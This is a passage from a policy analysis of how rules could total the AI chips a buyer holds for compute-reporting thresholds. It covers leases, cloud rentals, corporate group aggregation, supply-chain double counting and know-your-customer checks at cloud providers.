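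Delivery is the best date for adding a chip to the total, because both sides record it and the buyer can use the chip from then on. The rule can also require early notice when a buyer signs a binding order that would take it over the threshold. Options to buy more would count only once the buyer exercises them. Each chip should enter the total only once, on delivery, because counting it at both order and delivery would turn Buyer A's 7,200 chips into 14,400.

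A long filing deadline can easily mean that a report arrives after the system is already in use. The BIS proposal *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) set quarterly dates, with the first quarter's notice due on 15 April. A system that arrived on 2 January could have been in production by early February, more than two months before that notice. The proposal compensated by also asking for plans six months ahead. A rule based on deliveries needs a much shorter deadline for the first report, such as the 15 days that US businesses have under the cash rule quoted in the first section.

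### Purchases, leases and rented time

If a rule counts only purchases, a company can control a lot of compute and still have a counted total of zero. For example, a company might raise money by selling 5,000 chips to a finance company and leasing them back, which is an ordinary arrangement. It would keep using the chips but no longer own them. A rule about who can train a model should count the chips a company controls, whatever the contract is called.

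| How the company gets the compute | Amount to count | When it joins the total | When it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Chips received | Delivery | Resale or destruction |
| Lease of chips or servers | Chips leased | Delivery | Return to the owner |
| Reserved cloud capacity | Chips reserved, including idle ones | Start of the reservation | End of the reservation |
| Spot rental | Average number in use over 30 days | As the customer uses them | As the hours become older than 30 days |
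| Chips of its own design | Chips received from the manufacturer | Delivery | Resale or destruction |
| Merger | All chips the acquired company controls | Completion of the merger | As above for each type |

The rule needs to mention explicitly any chips that a company designs for itself, because Google, the largest owner of AI compute, designs its own TPUs. A rule that covered only chips "sold" to a buyer might miss them. The 2024 proposal covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which is broad enough to include these chips and those gained through a merger.

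If two companies with 3,000 H100s each merge, a stock trigger requires a report on the day the merger completes. Under a purchase count, the merged company's total could be zero if both companies bought their chips more than a year earlier. The drafter can fix this by treating the acquired company's chips as delivered on the day the merger completes.

Cloud contracts are harder to count because the customer pays for time. A reservation covers a set number of chips for a set term, so that number can be added to the total. A renewal shouldn't increase the total, since a customer that reserves 3,000 chips for January and again for February still has 3,000. Spot rental, in which a provider sells spare capacity that it can take back at short notice, has no fixed number of chips. The customer may use 200 on Monday and 9,000 on Tuesday.

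Cloud providers bill for chip-hours, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one runs. As Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out, the provider therefore knows the amount without looking at the customer's data or code. Their proposal converts chip-hours to total operations and applies the threshold to those. That works well for rented compute, but a developer may own some chips and rent others, and a single total needs a common unit. The conversion is

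average chips held = chip-hours ÷ hours in the period

For chips other than H100s, the customer first converts the hours. An hour on a B300 counts as about 3.4 H100-hours.

The length of the averaging period can determine whether a rental must be reported. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 H100s for ten days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Averaged over 30 days (720 hours), that is 10,000 chips, which requires a report. Averaged over a year (8,760 hours), it is only 822, which does not. Yet at 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, the customer could perform about 10²⁵ operations in those ten days, enough to reach the European Union's threshold for a training run.

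A period of one day would be too short, because it would produce reports about brief peaks. A retailer that rents 50,000 H100s for one day, perhaps to update its product recommendations, averages only 1,667 over 30 days. Thirty days seems a reasonable compromise, and it matches the length of the shortest training run allowed for in the previous section.

The company then adds everything together. If it owns 3,000 H100s, reserves another 1,500 and uses 576,000 H100-hours of spot capacity in 30 days, its total is

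3,000 + 1,500 + 576,000 ÷ 720 = 5,300

Rented chips will also appear in the cloud provider's total, because the provider owns them. The form should list owned and rented compute separately so that an official who adds up the country's compute doesn't count those chips twice.

A provider can also learn how much compute a customer plans to rent before the customer uses it. Egan and Heim say that customers often specify the total amount when they sign the contract, though some add more over time. They say providers should therefore monitor use continuously and start their checks before a customer reaches the threshold. The November 2026 rule also covers compute that a data center has yet to provide, so a signed contract can matter before the customer logs in.

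### Resale, retirement and replacement

Under a stock trigger, the company subtracts chips that have left its control. Each subtraction should require evidence, such as an invoice that names the new owner, a recycler's certificate or a receipt from the leasing company. Switching a chip off isn't enough, because the company can switch it back on. Similarly, the 180-day calculation in the merger rules includes assets from earlier purchases only if the buyer still holds them.

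Subtracting disposals makes less sense for a purchase count. If a company buys 6,000 H100s in March and sells 2,000 in June, it still had all 6,000 for three months, and its March report was correct. Subtracting the sale would also hide buyers that acquire and resell quickly. The only disposals a purchase count should clearly subtract are faulty chips replaced by the maker under warranty, because the replacements add no compute. Distributors need separate treatment because they buy in order to resell.

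Replacing old chips with new ones can raise the total even if the number of chips stays the same. A company with 4,500 H100s is below the threshold. If it scraps 1,500 of them and installs 1,500 B300s, it still has 4,500 chips, but its total is now

3,000 + 1,500 × 3.4 = 8,100 H100-equivalents

Another company might replace 6,000 H100s with about 1,760 B300s, which have the same total performance. A rolling count would require it to report these purchases, which come to nearly 6,000 H100-equivalents, although it ends up with no more compute than before. Under a stock trigger, its total would be about 12,000 for the few weeks in which it has both sets, then return to 6,000 once the old chips are gone. The rule should count both sets, since both can run, and let the company explain on the form that the increase is temporary.

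### Reports after the first one

A first report soon goes out of date. A company that reports 5,400 H100-equivalents in March could have 50,000 two years later, so the rule has to say when the company must report again.

One method is to start a new count after each report, as the business cash rule does. *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) gives an example. A business receives $11,000 in January and reports it. It then receives $4,000 in February, $6,000 in March and $12,000 in May for the same transaction. The February and March payments total exactly $10,000, which isn't "in excess of" the threshold, so the second report is due only after the May payment and covers all $22,000.

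For a large compute buyer, fixed steps of this kind would produce far too many reports. A company that doubled its compute about every six months, as OpenAI did between 2023 and 2025, would grow from 5,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents in nearly four years. If it had to report every further 5,000, it would file 200 reports over that time, and by the end it would be filing more than one every working day.

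If it instead reports each time its total doubles, it files only eight times. The general formula, for a company that has grown from the threshold T to a total of S, is

number of reports = 1 + log₂(S ÷ T), rounded down

Doubling suits small and medium-sized buyers but leaves wide gaps between reports for the largest ones. The company's eighth report comes at 640,000 and its ninth wouldn't come until 1.28 million. In between, it could add more compute than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

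Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act alone, a buyer that already held more than $50 million of a company's shares would have to file again to buy even one more. The antitrust agencies recognised in 1978 that this would bring in far more filings than they needed, according to the FTC, so they created further thresholds. By 2005 these stood at $100 million, $500 million, and 25 and 50 percent of the shares, subject to minimum values. LegalFix's *Acquisitions of voting securities not meeting or exceeding greater notification threshold* reproduces the regulation, which lets a buyer that has filed keep buying for five years without filing again, as long as it stays below the next threshold.

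Periodic updates avoid the wide gaps. With quarterly updates, the growing company would file about 15 times in four years, and an official could see its growth at regular intervals. But companies whose totals haven't changed must also file. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal, with quarterly notices and detailed follow-up questions about models and security, would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had reported, that would have been about 330 hours each. An update that contained only a total and a list of sites should take much less time.

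The best arrangement for frontier compute is probably a prompt first report, then quarterly updates, with an extra report within 15 days if the total has doubled since the last update. A company that grows steadily would almost never have to file the extra report. The requirement would mainly apply after a merger or a very large delivery, when waiting up to three months for the next update would matter most.

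A notice based on orders will sometimes be wrong, but updates make this much less of a problem. If Buyer A gives notice in November of a contract for 7,200 and then cancels after five deliveries, its next update shows 3,000 and the regulator can correct its file. Without updates, the regulator would still believe that Buyer A had more than twice as much compute as it did.

The rule also needs a way for the reporting duty to end. The 2024 proposal would have required a company with nothing more to report to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. These confirmations let officials distinguish a company that has fallen below the threshold from one that has stopped filing. They also keep a company whose total moves between 4,900 and 5,100 in the system, so it doesn't have to file a new first report each time it returns to 5,000.

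The yearly review recommended in the previous section can change the threshold while a company is partway through a purchase. The FTC dealt with this in 2005 by giving a buyer one year to reach the threshold that applied when it filed, even if the threshold later rose. For compute reports, it would be enough to apply a new threshold only to deliveries after a published date and to let companies that fall below it stop reporting after their next update.

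## Deciding which buyers count as one actor

Each total in the previous section belonged to one company, but a large buyer is often a group of companies, so a rule also has to specify which companies' chips are counted together. Suppose a parent company has no chips of its own. It owns 60 percent of company X, which has 400 H100s, and 45 percent of company Y, which also has 400. It owns only 30 percent of company Z, which has 300, but it can appoint most of Z's board. It also rents 55 percent of a data center with 1,000 H100s from company W, in which it owns no shares. The parent's total could range from zero to 2,100 H100s, depending on the test in the rule.

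### The tests and the totals they give

| Test | Chips count together if | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Same legal entity | One company, including its branches, has them | US restrictions on blacklisted companies before September 2025 |
| Majority ownership | One company owns at least half of the other | BIS's affiliates rule, now suspended |
| Control | One company can direct the other, whatever its stake | Customer checks in the November 2026 rule |
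| Ultimate parent | The same company is at the top of both ownership chains | BIS's licence requirement of November 2023 |
| Acting on another's behalf | One company buys for the other | The cash rule for banks |
| Acting together | The buyers have agreed on a common purpose | Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act |
| Main user | One customer uses more than half of a data center's compute | BIS's reading of its 2023 requirement |

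The next table applies some of these tests to the example group.

| Rule | Companies counted | Parent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Same legal entity | None | 0 |
| Majority ownership | X | 400 |
| Majority ownership or control | X, Z | 700 |
| At least 25 percent ownership, or control | X, Y, Z | 1,100 |
| At least 25 percent ownership, control or main use | X, Y, Z, W | 2,100 |

With a reporting threshold of 1,000 H100s, the parent would have to report only under the rules in the last two rows. Adding the control test to a majority-ownership rule means Z is counted too, but the test makes no difference with a 25 percent ownership threshold, because the parent owns 30 percent of Z.

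### Legal entities and majority ownership

BIS keeps an Entity List of companies that suppliers can't ship to without a licence. Until September 2025, it used a "legally distinct" standard to decide whether the restrictions also covered those companies' affiliates, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues New 50 Percent Rule On Affiliation* (2025). A listed company's foreign branch office is not legally distinct from it, according to Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025). A separately incorporated subsidiary was considered legally distinct, so the restrictions didn't apply to it even if the listed company owned all its shares.

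A legal-entity test is easy to apply, because a company knows what it has bought in its own name. But companies often set up a new subsidiary for each data center for tax or financing reasons, and each subsidiary would have a separate total.

BIS tried to replace this standard with an ownership threshold. Its affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025, extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies directly or indirectly own at least 50 percent. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies whose stakes of 30 and 20 percent together meet the threshold.

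For indirect ownership, the test is whether there is a majority stake at every link in the chain. Suppose a parent owns 60 percent of X, and X owns 60 percent of X2. Multiplying the stakes gives the parent only 36 percent of X2, but X2 still counts as part of the same actor because both stakes are majorities. If the parent owns 45 percent of Y, and Y owns all of Y2, the parent's share of Y2 is larger, at 45 percent, but Y2 does not count because the parent lacks a majority of Y. This makes sense for compute, since a majority owner can usually decide what a subsidiary does with all its chips.

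The BIS rule for combining stakes is harder to copy. BIS only needs to know whether a buyer belongs to restricted owners, so it doesn't matter which of them has the larger share. Under a compute trigger, the buyer's chips have to be added to a particular owner's total. If two unrelated companies own 30 and 20 percent of a third, neither can direct it alone, and there is no reason to add its chips to either total. A threshold of "50 percent or more" adds the chips of a joint venture with two equal owners to both owners' totals, whereas "more than 50 percent" adds them to neither.

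The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks. After a trade agreement with China, BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS published an extension through 10 January 2027 on the day the suspension was due to end. The text of the rule hasn't changed, and it will take effect again automatically unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the new date to the US–China trade truce, in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. Because the suspension seems tied to trade negotiations, it is weak evidence about whether the ownership test works.

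Most of the work of applying the test would evidently be in checking who owns each customer. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save only 245 licence applications. But Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) says that two of the lists name more than 3,000 parties and that the rule probably raised the number of restricted companies to tens of thousands. A supplier that knows a listed company owns part of its customer, but not how much, must either find out the percentage or apply for a licence and explain why it couldn't.

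Crowell & Moring advises that this duty continues during the suspension. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 notice, in which BIS says it is suspending all the changes the affiliates rule made.

### Control and the ultimate parent

The affiliates rule doesn't cover a company that a listed party controls without owning half of it, for example through board seats or management rights. BIS treats a large minority stake or overlapping board membership as a red flag instead, so the supplier has to look more closely before shipping.

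The November 2026 rule relies more on control, because its customer checks cover anyone who owns or controls a data center's customers. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A spinoff can reduce a parent's stake below half while leaving the same people in charge.

Control is more relevant than ownership to a compute trigger, because a company that can direct another's business can also direct how its chips are used. But control is harder to prove. A shareholder with 30 percent of the votes may control a company if the other shareholders are small and scattered, but have little influence if a single other shareholder holds the remaining 70 percent.

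The Hart-Scott-Rodino merger rules described in the previous section avoid much of this uncertainty by using a fixed definition. For a corporation, control means holding at least half of the votes or having the contractual power to appoint at least half of the directors. Under that definition, the example parent controls Z. A drafter could also use the parent's consolidated accounts, which normally include the companies it controls, and auditors check which companies are included.

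The ultimate-parent test follows the ownership chain to the top. BIS's 2023 licence requirement uses this test, so it covers a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company just as it covers the parent (National Law Review, *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, 2026).

For a compute trigger, this test has the advantage that a company normally has only one ultimate parent, so its chips count toward only one group's total. Under a 25 percent ownership test, the chips of a company with four equal owners would count toward four totals.

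But "ultimate parent" is clear only if the rule defines what connects one company to the next. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* pointed out that BIS gave no guidance on how to determine a company's headquarters or ultimate parent when it corrected its chip rules in April 2024. Holland & Knight reads the customer checks in the November 2026 rule as extending the idea of a parent from ownership to control. In the example group, that reading would add Z's 300 chips to the total.

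### Buying on another's behalf

Banks presume that separate companies with the same owner are independent. Under FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), a bank combines their cash transactions for reporting only if the facts show that they don't operate independently of each other or of their owner.

FinCEN's examples of such facts are that:

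- the businesses have the same employees and the same address
- one business repeatedly pays another's expenses from its bank account
- the businesses repeatedly pay the owner's personal expenses

In one of its cases, companies A and B have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds. The bank has already concluded, from what it learned in the ordinary course of business, that the companies aren't independent, so it now combines their cash transactions. When an employee of A deposits $6,000 in cash and an employee of B deposits $5,000 on the same day, the bank reports $11,000 and names both companies.

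FinCEN had applied the same reasoning to a real customer in a 2001 ruling. One man was the main owner of three businesses that sold and serviced cash machines, and each business had its own account. When one account was short, the businesses took money from the others, and they paid all their staff from a single account. FinCEN told the bank to count the three businesses together.

If one company pays for another's servers, or the same engineers schedule work on both companies' chips, the two are probably operating as one actor. A shared address is much weaker evidence, because dozens of unrelated companies may keep servers in the same building.

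The presumption that businesses with the same owner act independently doesn't suit compute. A bank sees only part of its customers' business, and two restaurants with the same owner have little reason to act as one. But a compute buyer knows which companies belong to its group, and an owner whose two subsidiaries operate separately today could have them train a model together next month. A rule about who could train a given model would do better to presume that a parent and its majority-owned subsidiaries are one actor. The parent could rebut this by showing that it has no power over a subsidiary's chips, for example because a court has put the subsidiary under an administrator.

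BIS also covers purchases made on another's behalf. It reads "for an entity" in its 2023 requirement to include cases where a restricted company was the purchaser "directly or indirectly". If a developer gives a finance company the money to order chips that the developer will use, the developer is the indirect purchaser. An ownership test could miss this because the two companies may have no shareholders in common.

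The same phrase covers much more in the November 2026 rule. According to Holland & Knight, it includes a data center's customer that only provides models to a restricted company. That breadth may suit an export control, but it would make a compute total meaningless, because a developer that sells model access to a thousand businesses would be using its chips "for" all of them. A reporting rule should cover buying chips or training a model on someone's instructions, but not selling that person a finished product.

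### Acting together

Two companies with different owners may still agree to combine their compute. Section 13(d) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 provides a model for treating them as one buyer. It requires anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it. It treats two or more people as one person if they act as a "partnership, limited partnership, syndicate, or other group" to acquire, hold or dispose of the shares.

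Three investors who each own 2 percent of a company don't have to disclose anything. If they agree to hold their shares together, perhaps to replace the board, they are a group with 6 percent and must file. Courts can infer an unwritten agreement from circumstantial evidence, but buying the same shares at about the same time isn't enough.

Buyers who agree to act together can trigger the reporting duty without buying anything more. In *GAF Corporation v. Milstein* (1971), a federal appeals court held that forming a group with enough shares could require a filing even if its members bought no more. A trigger based on total compute held would work the same way. If three companies with 2,000 H100s each agree to train a model together, they would count as one holder of 6,000 from the day of the agreement, above the previous section's illustrative threshold of 5,000.

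A compute rule has to define the group's purpose differently, however. Section 13(d) covers people who act together to acquire shares, and the equivalent for compute would include companies that order chips jointly to get a discount and then use them separately. There could be many such companies, and their combined chip count wouldn't correspond to any real system. The rule should instead cover buyers that agree to use their chips for the same training run or to let one buyer direct all the chips.

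Members of a group know what they have agreed and can report it, but a seller usually can't tell whether its customers are acting together. If three customers order the same servers in the same week, they may have a joint project, or the servers may just have come into stock.

### The main user

A drafter could also count the chips toward the total of the data center's main user, which BIS defines as whoever uses more than half of the total compute.

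In the example, the parent uses 55 percent of W's data center, so the test adds all 1,000 H100s to the parent's total, including the 450 that other customers use. If the parent's share fell to 50 percent, its total would fall by 1,000 even though it had given up only 50 chips.

The test also misses customers that divide their use among sites. A company that uses 400 of the 1,000 H100s at each of ten data centers uses 4,000 in all but isn't the main user of any site. The previous section's method avoids both problems by counting the chips that the customer reserves or uses, whatever its share of the site. Under that method, W adds 550 to the parent's total.

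The 50 percent test is still useful. A data center with one dominant customer may have been built for that customer, which could have an option to take the remaining capacity. A form could ask each reporting company to name the data centers where it is the main user, without adding the unused share to its total.

### AI developers, clouds and project companies

The largest developers have complicated ties to the companies that supply their compute. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the new for-profit company. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent and the right to appoint the board.

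Under a majority-ownership test, OpenAI would have no parent. Under a control test, its parent would be the foundation, which isn't a large buyer of chips, so the total would hardly change. But a 25 percent ownership test would also have linked OpenAI to Microsoft, which would have had to add the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Some of those chips were already in Microsoft's total, because OpenAI rents from it. That link looks wrong, since the two companies compete for customers and Microsoft doesn't direct OpenAI's training. OpenAI has raised more money since then, which may have taken Microsoft's stake below 25 percent. If so, the change in ownership alone would have cut Microsoft's total by more than a million H100-equivalents.

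Amazon and Google each own a minority of Anthropic and also rent compute to it. A test based on majority ownership or control would not count the three companies as one buyer. The rental is what matters for a compute total, because it adds Amazon's and Google's chips to Anthropic's total, not Anthropic's to theirs. If Anthropic uses more than half of Amazon's New Carlisle site, for instance, the main-user test would assign it all 818,000 H100-equivalents there, while counting actual use would assign it only the chips it rents.

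Project companies, which investors set up to own a single asset, are harder to classify. Press reports in October 2025 described one that would raise about $20 billion, buy Nvidia chips for the Colossus 2 data center and rent them to xAI (now SpaceXAI) for five years. If outside investors own most of such a company and appoint its managers, ownership and control tests both treat it as an independent buyer. The project company would then report the chips, though it has no AI researchers, and SpaceXAI's total would omit them. A test based on leasing or use would count them toward SpaceXAI's total.

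Other project companies own the buildings but not the chips. In October 2025, Meta announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80 percent of a joint venture for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, and that Meta would keep 20 percent. The venture would own the buildings and the long-lived power and cooling equipment and lease them to Meta. A rule that attributed chips to the site's owner would attribute Hyperion's chips to the funds. The rule therefore has to depend on who owns the chips and who has the right to use them, regardless of who owns the buildings.

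### Missed links and false links

Failing to link buyers that act together makes their total too low and could leave the regulator unaware of one of the few large buyers in the market. Linking unrelated buyers usually produces an unnecessary report, which does less harm, but too many false links would make the totals useless. Suppose an investment fund owns 30 percent of each of 20 start-ups, and each start-up has 300 H100s. A rule that links companies at 25 percent ownership would attribute all 6,000 chips to the fund, although the start-ups have nothing to do with each other. The fund may not have the right to ask them how many chips they have.

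Investigators already complain about cash reports that combine unrelated parties, so a compute report should list each company's chips separately and explain why that company is included. An official who doubts that a company belongs in the group can then subtract its chips from the total.

The drafter can also treat weaker links differently from stronger ones, as BIS does with its red flags. The best arrangement is probably to add up the chips of companies that the buyer majority-owns or controls, those that others buy on its behalf, and those that it leases or rents. The buyer would list stakes between 25 and 50 percent without adding the chips. In the example, the parent's total is

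400 + 300 + 550 = 1,250

with Y's 400 listed separately. Buyers that agree to pool their chips would add their totals together and file as a group.

Adding up a corporate group's purchases works best if the buyer reports them. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) says that suppliers can't comply with the affiliates rule unless they get ownership information up to a customer's ultimate owners. A parent company already has most of this information about its own group. A subsidiary may not know what its sister companies have bought, so the highest company in the group that the law can reach should have to add up the total.

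### What ownership registers can supply

A regulator needs a way to check what a buyer says about its own group. Many countries require companies to register their beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control them. The United Kingdom's register is public and covers anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or other significant influence or control. European Union countries keep similar registers, but the EU's Court of Justice ended general public access to them in 2022. The US register became much less useful in March 2025, when FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners.

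Officials can use these registers to confirm many majority owners and to discover that two apparently unrelated buyers belong to the same person. The registers are less reliable for smaller stakes. In the affiliates rule's example of stakes of 30 and 20 percent, a register that starts at 25 percent would show only the larger one. The British register also lists shareholdings in bands, with exactly 50 percent in the same band as 30 percent, so an official applying a "50 percent or more" test would have to ask for the exact figure.

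The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that many companies already need for financial trading, may be more useful for identifying ultimate parents. Its public database lists the parent that consolidates each company's accounts, unless the company claims an exemption. Reporting rules could require the code for every company named in a compute report, so officials would not have to match different spellings of the same name.

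Ownership registers do not show who rents a data center or which companies have agreed to train a model together. To find those links, the regulator would need the power to ask for contracts, including the leases of project companies whose registered owners are all investors.

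## Adding up purchases across sellers, resellers and cloud providers

A customer gives one agent of a licensed money transfer company $7,000 in cash to wire to someone, then gives a different agent of the company another $7,000 the same day. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both. FinCEN ruled in 2003 that the company must report the $14,000 because it knew the total and the cash rule counts agents as part of the institution, like branches. The ruling applied whether the customer sent the money to one recipient or two.

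Two distributors that each sell 700 chips to the same buyer are like the two agents, except that often no single company owns or supplies both. Many distributors are independent businesses, and one may sell Nvidia's chips while the other sells AMD's.

Suppose every seller must report a customer that buys at least T chips from it within the window. If the customer buys from N unconnected sellers, its unreported total can be as high as

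N × (T − 1)

which is just under N × T. With five sellers and a threshold of 1,000, that is 4,995 chips. If each of the five sells the customer 800, the regulator receives no reports on 4,000 chips.

Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. If a customer buys Q chips from N sellers, the largest seller must supply at least the average, Q ÷ N, so the customer is certain to appear in a report only if the threshold T is no higher than that. For a buyer of 5,000 chips, T could be at most 1,000 with five sellers and 250 with 20. A threshold of 250 would also cover every small customer that buys 250 chips from one seller and none elsewhere. Each report covers only one seller's sales, so an official might learn that the buyer exists without learning that it has 5,000 chips.

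### What each company in the chain knows

A chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it, and each of them has different records.

| Company | What it knows about quantity | What it knows about the buyer | What it knows about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry, such as TSMC | Every chip it makes for each designer | The designer | Only the type of chip |
| Chip designer, such as Nvidia | Every chip of its own design | Its direct customers, plus any names they pass on | Little |
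| Server builder, such as Dell or Supermicro | The chips in its own servers | Whoever ordered the servers | What the customer tells it |
| Distributor or reseller | The units it handles | The next buyer | What the customer tells it |
| Data center operator | The equipment in its own buildings | Its tenants | How much power they draw |
| Cloud provider | The chips it runs and the hours it rents out | The account holder | The size, length and networking of each rental |
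| User | All the chips it owns or rents | Itself | Everything |

TSMC's records cover several competing designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. US rules already use foundries as a checkpoint, but only to check who designed a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote due diligence rules for foundries and chip packagers in January 2025. Under an amendment (BIS, 2026), these companies must still presume that certain advanced chips fall under the export controls unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved the designer. When they make this check, it may still be undecided which data center will get the chips.

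The chip designer can count every chip it sells but may know only which company paid. Nvidia reports its revenue by billing location and does not have to disclose where the chips physically go, according to TrendForce (2025). Taipei Times (2025) reported that many Nvidia customers use Singapore as a central billing location, although few deliveries go there.

One US rule depends on a chip designer's shipment totals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau (BIS) reviews licenses for certain chips going to China. Under one condition in the Federal Register text, total shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed 50 percent of the shipments to customers for use in the United States. To calculate that percentage accurately, the designer has to know how many of the chips it sold to server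 builders ended up in American data centers.

To get that information, a seller has to ask the next company in the supply chain. When the US Commerce Department wanted to know how Nvidia's chips had reached China, Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia, according to a report by The Information that Znews' *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia* summarises. Governments also have trouble following hardware through the chain. In 2025 Singapore traced a set of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips as far as Malaysia. A minister said that Singapore did not know for certain whether they had stayed there, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

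The companies that can count the most chips are therefore the furthest in the supply chain from the people using them. A rule could put Nvidia in the same position as the money transfer company by making its distributors send it each customer's name and quantity. Nvidia could then add up a customer's purchases from all its distributors, but not that customer's purchases of AMD chips or Google's TPUs. Distributors would also object to giving Nvidia their customer lists, because Nvidia could then sell to those customers directly.

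### Counting each chip once

If every seller reports every sale, the same chips can appear several times. If Nvidia sells 1,000 chips to a server builder, which sells them to a distributor, which sells them to a data center, the three reports add up to 3,000 chips. If the data center then rents all of them to an AI developer and reports that too, the total is 4,000.

An official can correct for this by subtracting what each company passes on:

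chips held = chips received − chips sold on

| Company | Received | Sold on | Still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server builder | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Distributor | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Data center | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| All three | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The rental doesn't change the last column, because the data center still owns the chips.

This method can also reveal a missing report. If neither the distributor nor the data center reports the sale between them, the distributor still appears to hold 1,000 AI chips with nowhere to run them, and an official can ask where the chips are.

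A simpler rule would count only the sale to the company that will install the chips. It would require one report per batch instead of three, but the seller would have to know whether its customer will install the chips or resell them. If the seller mistakes a reseller for the installer, the official sees an ordinary data center purchase and has no reason to ask about it.

### Four ways to find the total

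The next table applies four methods to the buyer with 800 chips from each of five sellers.

| Method | What the regulator receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer reports its own total | One report of 4,000 chips | Nobody else confirms the figure |
| Sellers send all but the smallest sales to a central register | Five records of 800 chips | Many records concern small buyers |
| Companies record the serial number of each chip | 4,000 numbers and their latest holder | The numbers have to be genuine |
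| An official matches sellers' records to the buyer's report | A report of 4,000 chips and five records of 800 | Both sides have to file, and identify the buyer in the same way |

The cheapest way to add up purchases across sellers is to have the buyer report them. Importers of listed chemicals already add up their purchases from different suppliers. But if the buyer files nothing, the regulator has no other record of the purchases.

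With a central register, sellers record every sale above a low floor, F, and the regulator compares each buyer's total with the much higher threshold, T. A buyer can then acquire at most about N × F from N sellers without appearing in the register, instead of N × T. With a floor of 50 chips and five sellers, that is under 250 chips.

The number of records would be manageable. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If each record covered at least 50 of them, there would be at most 400,000 records in total for each stage of the supply chain. US financial institutions file about 50 times that many currency transaction reports in a single year. Security is the greater problem, because the register would contain much of the industry's order book. Sastry and colleagues worried about spies when they discussed a registry of chips.

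Serial numbers eliminate double counting, because the same number appears at each resale. They also let an inspector check whether the chips in a building are the ones on the invoice. But according to Znews, The Information reported that some customers had copied or altered the serial numbers of servers with Nvidia chips. A number on a label or in a server's software is therefore weak evidence that a particular chip is present. A cryptographic key built into the chip would be much harder to copy, but somebody would still have to check it.

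Matching the buyer's records against the sellers' can reveal errors in either. If the buyer reports 3,200 chips, the sellers' records show 4,000, and one seller's sales account for exactly 800, the official can ask about that order first. The difference may be due to a late delivery or a return.

Tax collection offers some evidence that matching works. The US Internal Revenue Service compares people's tax returns with what banks and other payers report about them. For the tax years 2014 to 2016, it estimated that people misreported about 6 percent of the income for which it had substantial reports from payers but no tax withheld, and 55 percent where it had few reports or none. The gap is so large that the payers' reports probably account for much of it, though part must come from the kinds of income involved, since small businesses that deal in cash earn much of the income in the second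 group.

Matching buyers' reports against sellers' records can't reveal a purchase that both leave out. For frontier compute, the most practical combination seems to be a report from the buyer and sales lists from chip designers and server builders. There are few enough of these companies for a regulator to know them all. Small resellers would have to supply records only when the buyer's report and the sales lists disagree.

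### Know-your-customer checks at cloud providers

None of these methods shows who rents the chips after the data center installs them. Egan and Heim proposed that US cloud providers run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone renting enough compute to train a frontier model. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models at the time, so that the checks would apply to only a handful of models.

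The provider would identify the customer, its directors and its beneficial owners, and ask in general terms what the compute is for. It would also investigate any subletting of the compute. It would report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government, such as one whose funding has no clear source, or one that asks for far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models. A provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't take back an exported chip.

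The provider's bills are the basis of the scheme. Suppose a customer rents 8,000 H100s for 90 days. The bill shows 17.3 million chip-hours, and at the H100's full 16-bit speed these could perform

17.3 million × 3,600 × 990 trillion ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

At 40 percent utilisation, the figure is about 2.5 × 10²⁵. If the customer calculates at 8 bits instead, it is about 4.9 × 10²⁵. The provider can't tell from the bill which is right, but all three exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

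Providers also can't tell from a bill alone whether the customer was training a model or running one. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster and how its chips are networked, which a customer normally specifies when ordering. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*, arguing that providers can use information they mostly already have to estimate how much compute a job used and whether it was large-scale training or inference, without reading the customer's code or data. They describe four roles for providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules.

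This evidence is indirect. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that a customer's stated purpose can be hard to verify. This matters less for an aggregation trigger, because the total depends on how much compute the customer rents, not on how the customer uses it.

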